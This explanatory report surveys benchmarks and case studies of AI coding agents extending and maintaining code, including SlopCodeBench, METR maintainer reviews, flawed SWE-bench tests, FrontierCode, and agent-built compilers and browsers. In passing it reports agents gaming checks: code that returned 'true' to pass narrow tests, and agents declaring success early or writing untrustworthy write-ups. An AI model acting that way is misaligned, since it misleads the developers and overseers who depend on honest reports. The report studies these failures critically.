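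People also give agents longer jobs as the models improve, and longer jobs need disproportionately more tokens. METR's time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year. If the number of steps grew at the same rate, from 100 to 1,000, the formula implies that input tokens would rise 93-fold, from 11 million to about a billion. That would far outweigh a 13-fold fall in price. If the scaffold summarised the history every 100 steps, the longer run would use about 115 million tokens, roughly 11 times as many as the shorter one, and the bill would stay about the same. Whether the longest jobs become more or less expensive may therefore depend on how much history an agent can safely discard.

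Cheaper tokens would have saved little of the GPU time in Epoch AI's test. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a given score has been falling six times faster than the cost of computing power. Epoch AI's researchers also had to check every result themselves because they could not trust the agents' write-ups, and lower token prices do not reduce that work.

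## SlopCodeBench: code that gets worse as the agent extends it

Most of the tests described so far end when the agent hands in its work, so they don't measure how easy the code is to extend. In SlopCodeBench, a benchmark from March 2026, agents write a program and then extend it to meet a series of new requirements. In about three-quarters of runs the code became more tangled, and in a similar share it became more repetitive. No agent completed every stage of any problem. This supports the complaint that bugs pile up. It is much less clear that tangled code makes agents fail, because the benchmark's measure of tangling barely predicts whether an agent will pass the next stage.

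### How a passing test can hide a bad design

Suppose an online shop's code calculates delivery charges in one function. An agent is asked to add express delivery, so it copies the function and changes one line. Every test passes. When the shop later raises its charges, someone has to change both copies, and if they miss the express copy, express customers pay the old price. A test that runs only once, before the charges change, gives the copied code the same score as a tidier design.

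In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests with several changes miss this problem too. Some start from code people wrote, and others give the agent a clean copy of the code before each change, so it never has to build on its own early decisions.

SlopCodeBench has 36 hand-written problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196. The agent starts with an empty folder. At each later stage it receives new instructions and the folder from the previous stage, but no record of the earlier conversation. The instructions describe what the program must do and leave its internal design to the agent. They include some examples, but the agent never sees the tests, which run the program and check its output.

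A program passes a stage only if it passes all the tests for that stage and every earlier one. SlopCodeBench also reports two less strict scores. The isolated score excludes the tests from earlier stages, and the core score covers only the new behaviour that the instructions explicitly mention or show.

### Measuring tangled and repetitive code

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions such as "if". Each function f gets a "mass" that also depends on its number of lines:

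mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a CC of 3 and 16 lines, and one large function with a CC of 12 and 36 lines. The small ones have a mass of 12 each and the large one has a mass of 72, so erosion is 72/192, or 0.38. If an agent adds a feature inside the large function and raises it to a CC of 20 and 64 lines, its mass becomes 160 and erosion rises to 0.57. If the agent instead puts the feature in two new functions, each with a CC of 4 and 16 lines, erosion falls to 0.32.

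In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function. Over eight stages, the function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its CC rose from 13 to 92, which multiplied its mass by about 18. The function first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the last stage, the agent had replaced this with a hand-written loop that had a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

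Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. If 30 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern and 50 are duplicates, with 10 lines in both groups, verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35.

*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a post by the benchmark's lead author, gives an example of duplication from a program that simulates digital circuits. At stage 3, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function for reading numbers. Stage 4 required the program to accept unknown values too, so the agent copied the function and adapted the copy. Adding one setting to the original would have been enough. The agent added more than 4,500 lines over the following stages without merging the two functions.

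### One problem, stage by stage

In the code_search problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. Stage 1 covers exact text and simple text patterns in Python files. For each match, the program prints a record with the rule's name and the match's position. Stage 2 adds JavaScript and C++, so an agent that assumed Python throughout its code has to rework it. Stage 5 adds three more languages, and the agent has to rework the code again.

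Stage 3 introduces rules that match the structure of code instead of its text. The lead author's post compares how several models handled this. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already had a function that applied the text rules. It made that function skip the new rules, handled them in a separate loop, and copied the code that builds the records. Four places in the program then depended on the record format. GPT-5.2-Codex put everything in one function of more than 140 lines. Opus 4.5 extended its existing function more cleanly, but its program prepared every structural rule again for each file.

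If a later stage changed the format of the records, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have to update all four places. If it missed one, a test at that stage could fail, and that test would keep failing when it ran again at later stages, until the agent fixed the mistake. The post shows how the design creates this risk, but it doesn't link any failed test to the copied code.

By stage 5, after the agent has also had to add automatic fixes, the design can be hard to follow. Orlanski and colleagues reproduce one solution whose main search function has 117 lines, with branches for every kind of rule inside a single loop.

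### What happened across the benchmark

The revised paper covers 15 models. GPT-5.5 did best, but it passed only 14.8% of stages. Its core score was 66.8% and its isolated score was 28.1%, so it usually implemented the behaviour the instructions spelled out but often missed less obvious cases. At nearly half of the stages where all its new features worked, the program still failed a test from an earlier stage. Some of these failures may be old bugs that the agent never fixed, and others may be features that later changes broke.

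This is good evidence that bugs persist as agents extend their own work, but the conditions were unusually hard because nobody told the agents which tests had failed. In a real project, users would report bugs, and the agent in the login example could see the failing test.

Averaged over the models, the core score fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per stage rose 2.2-fold. The average number of complicated functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Verbosity grew mostly because of copied code. Duplication rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

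Later stages may also be harder in themselves, and a larger program takes longer to read even when it is well organised. The falling scores and rising costs therefore don't show how much harm the agents' own design choices did.

### Comparison with code that people maintain

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. These human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects and 77% of the agents' runs. The difference was smaller for verbosity, which rose in 68% of the human projects.

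The comparison probably exaggerates how much worse the agents' code is. The researchers based many of the wasteful patterns on code written by agents, so the measure may miss clutter more typical of people. Duplication can also result from a reasonable design. The Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

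The speed of decline is also hard to compare. Erosion grew about five times as much per stage in the agents' programs as it did between sampled versions of human projects. But each stage adds a whole feature, while two sampled versions might differ by months of work or one small repair.

### Telling agents to write cleaner code

In the main runs, Orlanski and colleagues told agents only to solve the task. They also tested an "anti-slop" instruction that warned against habits such as writing oversized functions, long chains of "if" statements and variables used only once.

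| Model | Instruction | Stages passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Solve the task | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Solve the task | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Solve the task | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
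| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

With this instruction, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project and almost as concise. Much of the difference from human code therefore depends on what the user asks for. However, the instruction names several of the faults the researchers measure, so the code may not have improved as much in other ways.

The cleaner programs still tended to get worse as they grew, and only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first stage and the last. Cleaner code did not help the agents pass more stages. GPT-5.5 passed 11 fewer, although some of that difference could be chance, since the researchers report one run for each instruction. A second instruction, to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards, also reduced erosion without raising the pass rate.

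Agents might do better if they knew the reasons for earlier decisions. *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026) argues that an agent without this knowledge can't tell a deliberate design choice from an accidental one, so it adds a patch instead of reorganising the code. The critique prefers a supervised approach, in which a person plans the design first and gives it to the agent. This objection fairly limits how far the results apply, but the agents' files survived from one stage to the next, so an agent could have left notes on its design for later stages.

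### Newer models have barely raised the score

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. In November 2026 it included these results:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Stages passed | Core score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
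| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

The best score, GPT-6 Astra's, is only three stages higher than GPT-5.5's. METR's time horizons, by contrast, grew quickly in 2026. One possible reason for the small gain is that to pass a stage, the agent must work out details that the instructions leave implicit. In code_search, for instance, the instructions show the order of some matches in an example but don't give a rule for it. Orlanski and colleagues checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but they don't report how well people do on them.

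Dex Horthy, founder of the software company HumanLayer, presented a smaller test in September 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* reports that it used six problems with 30 stages. Fable and Sol each passed ten stages, and two runs of the Chinese model Kimi K3 passed eight and seven. All the models accumulated defects as the problems went on.

Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a secondary summary, identifies the first two models as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with one run each. Sol scored 33% on Horthy's six problems, more than twice the 14.3% it scored on all 36, so the six were probably easier than average. Horthy doesn't consider the test statistically conclusive.

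Horthy's conference talk *Why Software Factories Fail* (2026) attributes such results to reinforcement learning that rewards coding models only for passing tests. A fix that makes the next change harder earns the same reward as a clean one, and the added difficulty may not appear for months. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* describes the debate that followed Horthy's claim that better scaffolds can't solve this problem. The anti-slop results suggest that models can still write cleaner code after this training, but often don't unless asked.

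### HumanLayer's abandoned codebase

Horthy's view also comes from a failed experiment at HumanLayer. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the company let agents develop software with little supervision for three or four months, leaving questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. HumanLayer ended up with a codebase of 30,000 to 40,000 lines in which four processes exchanged messages through several channels, and it eventually abandoned all of it.

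According to Horthy's talk, the company tried fully unattended development in July 2025, when models were much weaker than those of late 2026. The company also had no comparison project in which people reviewed the code. The experience still changed its approach. In Heavybit's *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy says he used to advise people to read only an agent's plans, but came to doubt that models can write good code unattended.

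HumanLayer has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells a platform for supervising coding agents. Its Y Combinator listing promotes the platform as a way to work faster "without AI slopping up your codebase". But Horthy concedes in the talk that existing benchmarks can't prove the broader claim about long-term quality.

### Does it matter if only agents read the code?

Some developers think that tangled code matters little as long as the software works. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a company whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. Agents work from specifications and scenarios that describe how the software should behave. StrongDM found that ordinary tests were not enough, because its agent sometimes passed narrow ones by writing code that returned "true". It responded by checking behaviour more thoroughly, still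 without human code review.

There is a reasonable case for this. Programmers avoid long, branching functions partly because people find them hard to follow, and a model may cope with them better. Rewriting may also take little effort for an agent. In an interview with Snorkel AI, the benchmark's lead author said that badly nested code can take more work to understand than to rewrite.

Orlanski and colleagues found almost no relationship between how eroded the code was after one stage and how well agents did on the next, although agents should do worse after more erosion if tangled code hampers them. The correlation between erosion and the next stage's pass rate was −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Across nine definitions of erosion, the strongest correlation was only −0.136. The number of lines of code was a better predictor, at −0.212, but this may be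 because programs are longest at the later stages, which are possibly harder.

Reducing erosion in the anti-slop experiment didn't raise pass rates either. Opus 5.5 also wrote much less eroded code at its higher reasoning effort, but passed slightly fewer stages. These results don't rule out an effect of erosion on pass rates, because the correlation combines different problems and models, and both the anti-slop instruction and the extra reasoning may have changed more than the code's structure. A better test would give agents a clean and a tangled version of the same working program, then ask them to add the same feature to each.

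Erosion is slightly better at predicting the cost of the next stage, with a correlation of 0.167. The number of lines again predicts cost much better, at 0.502. That fits the earlier finding that agents spend most of their tokens on reading. It also suggests that duplication could be expensive even for agents that handle complicated functions well, because every unnecessary copy gives them more to read.

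These results cover at most eight stages. Horthy suggests, from experience, that a fast-changing codebase may become difficult for agents after three to six months, and people may then have to take over. In HumanLayer's experiment, agents could not fix one fault despite repeated prompting and research, so while the service was down, an engineer had to investigate code that nobody had read for months.

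## Code that passes its tests and would still be rejected

Even when code passes its tests, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for a shared project, usually reviews it before it is added and can reject it. METR had maintainers review changes by agents from 2024 and 2025 that had passed the tests, and found about half unacceptable, even after adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human work. On a test from October 2026 that imitates this kind of review, the best models still score just under 50%. But the agents in these studies had only one attempt, and they might have fixed many of the defects if a reviewer had commented on them.

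### What the tests leave out

In open-source projects, a contributor submits a change as a "pull request". A maintainer either merges it into the main version of the code or asks for revisions, sometimes several times.

SWE-bench leaves this stage out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a change succeeds if it passes two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail before the change and should pass after it, showing that the fault is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests should pass both before and after, showing that the change hasn't broken anything else.

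An example from METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows what such tests can miss. The task was to write a function that cuts text between visible characters. Computers store some emoji as several codes, so an ordinary cut can split one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's function passed all 26 of the project's test cases and worked as well as the human version. But the agent wrote its own code for counting characters when the project already had a function for this, and it added unnecessary input checks. It also fell short of the project's standards for tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

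### Eighteen real tasks, none ready to merge

That task was one of 18 that METR took from two open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The maintainers needed 20 minutes to four hours for each, and 1.3 hours on average. An outsider would probably have needed longer, so many of these may be three-hour tasks by the measure METR uses for time horizons.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in a basic scaffold and unable to see the tests, passed them in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff picked one run at random for each task and read 15 of those runs. None was fit to merge, not even the four that had passed every test.

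| Defect | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Each run had at least three of these five defects. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Code that passed the tests therefore still left about a third of the 1.3 hours of work to do. METR's staff made these rough estimates by comparing each change with the human version.

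The pass rate of 38% is about what one would expect from METR's time horizon of about an hour for the same model. These real tasks were therefore no harder than METR's usual ones when scored by automatic tests alone. The agent did much worse only when people also judged qualities that the tests didn't measure.

The sample is tiny, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. The model may also have been unrepresentative. A commenter on *METR research update*, a forum post about the study, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users want.

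### Maintainers review changes that passed SWE-bench

METR's second study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used more models than the first and had real maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents, because in the first study the agents had written too few tests in every run that passed the project's tests.

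As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment lowered the share of the agents' test-passing changes that would be rejected from between half and two-thirds to about half.

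Small objections don't explain the gap between the maintainers' judgments and the automatic tests. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes, so METR checked whether they were being too strict by also counting a change as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes reached at least 80%, but the agents' scores were still only about half of their scores on the automatic tests.

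The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed without properly solving the problem. In many cases where earlier models had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 produced changes whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

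When METR converted the results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes by the automatic tests but only about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. That ratio may not hold for three-hour tasks, because SWE-bench's repairs are short. The human versions in this sample changed about 17 lines on average. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

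The control is slightly unfair to the agents. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, because these were already part of their projects. Most human contributors also revise their work after feedback, so METR was often comparing an agent's first attempt with a person's final version.

### Tests that reject correct code

Automatic tests can also fail code that works. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138.

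In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in one particular way. For example, one problem was to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail.

Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention. One such problem came from a human-written change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

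About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some of the 12 short repairs that all 19 agents failed in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study may be among the flawed problems.

Models can still pass unfair tests if they have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the human solution or details of the problem text for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

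METR found far fewer unfair tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. The two results are compatible. OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are likely to be common, while METR's sample was small and included older models that made more real mistakes. The studies also used different standards, and code that works correctly can still not be good enough to merge. A SWE-bench score can therefore understate how often an agent's code works and overstate how often a maintainer would accept it.

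### FrontierCode: grading for a merge

The company Cognition designed its FrontierCode benchmark to avoid both accepting bad code and rejecting valid code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which later versions largely keep. Open-source maintainers write the tasks for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each, and list what a change must do to be merged. They test these criteria with a deliberately lazy solution, which should fail, and a valid solution that differs from their own, which should pass.

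Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to merge it. The rest cover qualities such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, so a change that misses only non-blocking criteria worth 20% of the total weight scores 80%.

Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there can't detect the fault. Other checks detect edits to unrelated files, and a language model judges style. When a good solution differs from the reference only in its names, a language model adapts the tests to fit it, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem.

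One task was to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings, and to use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each multi-line warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The output on the screen is the same, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change scored zero.

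Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent could infer from the request and the existing code. For instance, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Points lost |
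|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Maintainers might accept a larger share of its changes than that, because acceptable changes also lose points for minor faults. If its acceptable changes scored 90% on average, about 55% would be mergeable. The models also differ more on the new version. The two leaders lost about ten points each, while Kimi K3 lost more than 26, so weaker models seem to have more trouble with the larger tasks and stricter criteria.

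Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a coding agent, Devin. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used FrontierCode 1.1 to promote its SWE-2 model as nearly equal to Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. The new version doesn't obviously favour the company, since SWE-2's score fell by more than half. But Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes them hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page carries the label "Not enough info".

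In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious security flaws in real software. The models rarely blocked every known attack while preserving the program's correct behavior. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. However, the flaws were unusually complex, and the researchers varied how much correct and complete information they gave the models, so the low success rate may partly reflect poor instructions.

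### Lack of ability or lack of instruction

Whether these defects show a lack of ability depends partly on what the agents knew. No agent could have worked out from the problem description that a test needed the name `get_annotation`. In METR's first study, the instructions didn't require documentation for the new code, although an attentive newcomer would have noticed that the rest of the project had it. They did require the agent to run the project's style checks, yet three of the four runs that passed the tests still had formatting, style or type errors. More instructions might not have prevented these errors.

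Other defects arose because the agent missed something in the project itself. One Hypothesis task was to generate test data for type aliases, which are alternative names for data types. A maintainer had advised handling them much like an existing feature. The human solution first checks whether the user has supplied their own rule for generating the data. The agent's version left out this check and failed two tests. The agent could probably have learned of the check by reading the code for the existing feature. This resembles the terminal runs in which agents had the information they needed but didn't use it.

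FrontierCode gives better evidence on this question because its prompts include the project's rules for testing, formatting and style. The best models still lose half the points, so a lack of written rules can't explain most of their failures. Cognition argues that a good agent should infer what the user wants from an informal request, and counts failure to do so as a weakness of the model.

New human contributors make similar mistakes, but they get comments and a chance to revise. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, another audit of coding tests, points out that open-source problem descriptions were often just the start of a long exchange between contributors and maintainers. An agent that receives only the description has to guess what the rest of the exchange would have settled. METR's studies never gave the agents a second attempt, so they can't show how many rejected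 changes would have passed after a round of comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that its agents were incapable of passing review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

Comments would probably help most with specific, local faults. If a reviewer told the agent to use the existing function for counting characters, the agent would have little left to work out, as when the failing test in the login example showed it what to fix. But each round of comments takes some of the maintainer's time, and the maintainer has to find the fault first, which is harder when an incomplete security repair passes every test. An agent also might not abandon a bad design after criticism. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied kept their original approach through many rounds of review.

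## Software built by agents over days: a C compiler, a web browser and a proof

In early 2026, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor each let a team of agents build a large program over a week or more with little human help, and both programs partly worked. Anthropic's compiler translated several real programs correctly but got up to one in seven randomly generated programs wrong. Cursor's browser could display real web pages, but two days after the announcement its published code would not compile. The software trainer Jason Gorman argues that both projects failed silently. This is partly true of the compiler, but the browser's faults produced many error messages. By contrast, a computer could check every step of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026.

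### Sixteen agents write a compiler

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C language in two weeks. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of Rust code and cost just under $20,000 in total, or about 20 cents a line.

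No agent was in charge, and each one worked in its own copy of the project, usually picking whatever seemed the most obvious next problem. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only one claim and the other agent had to choose another task. After each task, the scaffold started a new session with an empty context window, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress notes for the next session.

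A few agents had special jobs. One merged duplicate code, because the other agents often wrote new versions of functions that already existed. Others worked on speed, documentation and the overall design.

According to Carlini, the compiler could build working versions of Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as widely used programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it could not build every project, and the programs it produced were slow. It also relied on GCC, a long-established compiler, for one early phase of starting Linux on x86 machines, because the code for that phase must fit in 32 kilobytes and the agents' compiler produced more than 60. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.

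### What went wrong and what helped

Most of Carlini's own effort went into tests and feedback. Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so that an agent could recognise a new fault.

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic checks on every change, then tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations. Fixes and new features still frequently broke something else, and Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of the model's ability. SlopCodeBench found a similar problem in much smaller programs, which often failed tests from earlier stages.

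The worst coordination failure came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test. The kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. The scaffold compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the scaffold recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. With 3,000 files, halving the set of possible files each time would isolate one faulty file in about 12 rounds. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files.

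### Does the compiler work?

On some fresh Linux installations, the compiler could not build the "Hello world" example in its own instructions because it failed to find two standard files. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes this failure and a harder test, in which the compiler handled all 2,844 C files of the Linux kernel without an error, but the linker could not join the results into a working kernel. This may not contradict Carlini's result, because the test seems to have used the compiler's own assembler, which Carlini had called buggy, while the demonstration used GCC's.

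The same tester used the compiler to build the database SQLite. The resulting program gave correct answers, but a benchmark that took 10 seconds with GCC's unoptimised version took 2 hours and 6 minutes. A single query accounted for about 98% of that time, and without it the new version would have been roughly ten times slower than GCC's. harshanu.space mainly blames poor use of registers, the processor's fastest storage, but the effects it estimates add up to a slowdown of about 12 times, while this query ran 158,000 times slower. The two versions were probably not carrying out the same steps. The compiler may therefore have mistranslated the part of SQLite that decides how to run a query, a fault that a test would miss if it checked only the answers.

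Regehr (2026), whose research group develops tools for testing compilers, looked for wrong answers more systematically. The tools generate random C programs, and a tester compares each compiled program's output with a known answer or with the output from another compiler. In an earlier run, the new compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bugs, giving it only a short failing example of each and other compilers for comparison. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each tool revealed no more errors. The remaining error rate for programs of this kind is therefore probably below about 1 in 67,000.

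The 11 bugs were mostly basic mistakes about the rules of C, such as how to convert between signed and unsigned numbers. Regehr says a serious compiler would not contain them. But the repairs suggest that the design was fairly sound. As Regehr points out, the agents could have built a compiler so specialised for its tests that it could never handle other code.

Regehr's tools generate only valid programs, so they don't test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones, as it should. Shape of Code (2026) found that Claude's compiler often accepts them because it does no type checking. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, confirmed this with a program that Claude's compiler accepts and GCC rejects. Across eight standard workloads, it found that programs built with Claude's compiler ran on average at less than 30% of the speed of those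 built with GCC, and one crashed consistently on an Arm processor. In Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, a simulator program produced correct output but ran at a little over a third of the speed of GCC's optimised version.

### Two thousand agents write a browser

Cursor announced its browser, FastRender, in January 2026. Lin, the engineer behind the project, wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin later told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with around 300 on each machine.

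Cursor didn't publish the browser's cost, but it was probably much higher than the compiler's. During the interview, Lin showed one group of agents that had been working on page styling for 46 hours. Its counters showed 12.9 billion and 514 million tokens, apparently for input and output. At the GPT-5.6 Sol prices used earlier, those tokens would cost between $22,000 and $80,000, depending on how much of the input was cached. This is only a rough estimate because Cursor used older models with different prices.

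Lin's second account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes how Cursor arrived at its final way of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | What happened |
|---|---|
| One agent, repeatedly told to keep going | It lost track of the work and often declared success far too early |
| Equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file | They forgot to release their claims, and 20 agents did the work of one to three |
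| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | The slowest worker delayed everyone, and agents on a wrong course continued until the next round |
| A lead agent that also made the plans | It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and claimed to have finished early |
| Planners that divide the work among sub-planners and workers | It ran for a week without intervention, with a small, steady rate of errors |

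The agents with equal status also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, so the project went long periods without progress. In the final arrangement, one planner is responsible for the whole goal and delegates parts of it to other planners, which can delegate further. Each worker completes one task and sends back a report that includes its concerns and any departures from the plan. Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work because it had become a bottleneck.

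To limit drift, Cursor had agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, summarise their history when the context window filled up, and question their assumptions. It still had to restart agents periodically.

Some problems came from the instructions. When Cursor told agents to implement web standards, they spent their time on obscure features. They did not balance speed against other goals until Cursor asked them to and imposed time limits. An early version used a design that could not grow into a full browser. Lin blames the instructions for much of this, although an experienced developer would probably have known without being told that a browser must be reasonably fast.

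Agents also imported existing libraries for parts of a browser that was supposed to be built from scratch. The forum commenter nindalf found that these included libraries for reading web pages and style sheets. Willison reports that one agent brought in a ready-made JavaScript engine because other agents had not finished theirs.

### The browser that would not compile

At first, Cursor required every change to be fully correct before an agent could submit it. One small error could stop the whole project, because many agents would abandon their tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor later allowed temporary errors. Lin says these errors remained few and did not accumulate, but that such a system needs a final clean-up before release.

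The code outsiders first tried had evidently not had one. On 16 January, two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that compilation stopped with 34 errors. None of the previous 100 saved versions compiled cleanly either, and recent changes had gone into the main version while its automatic checks were failing.

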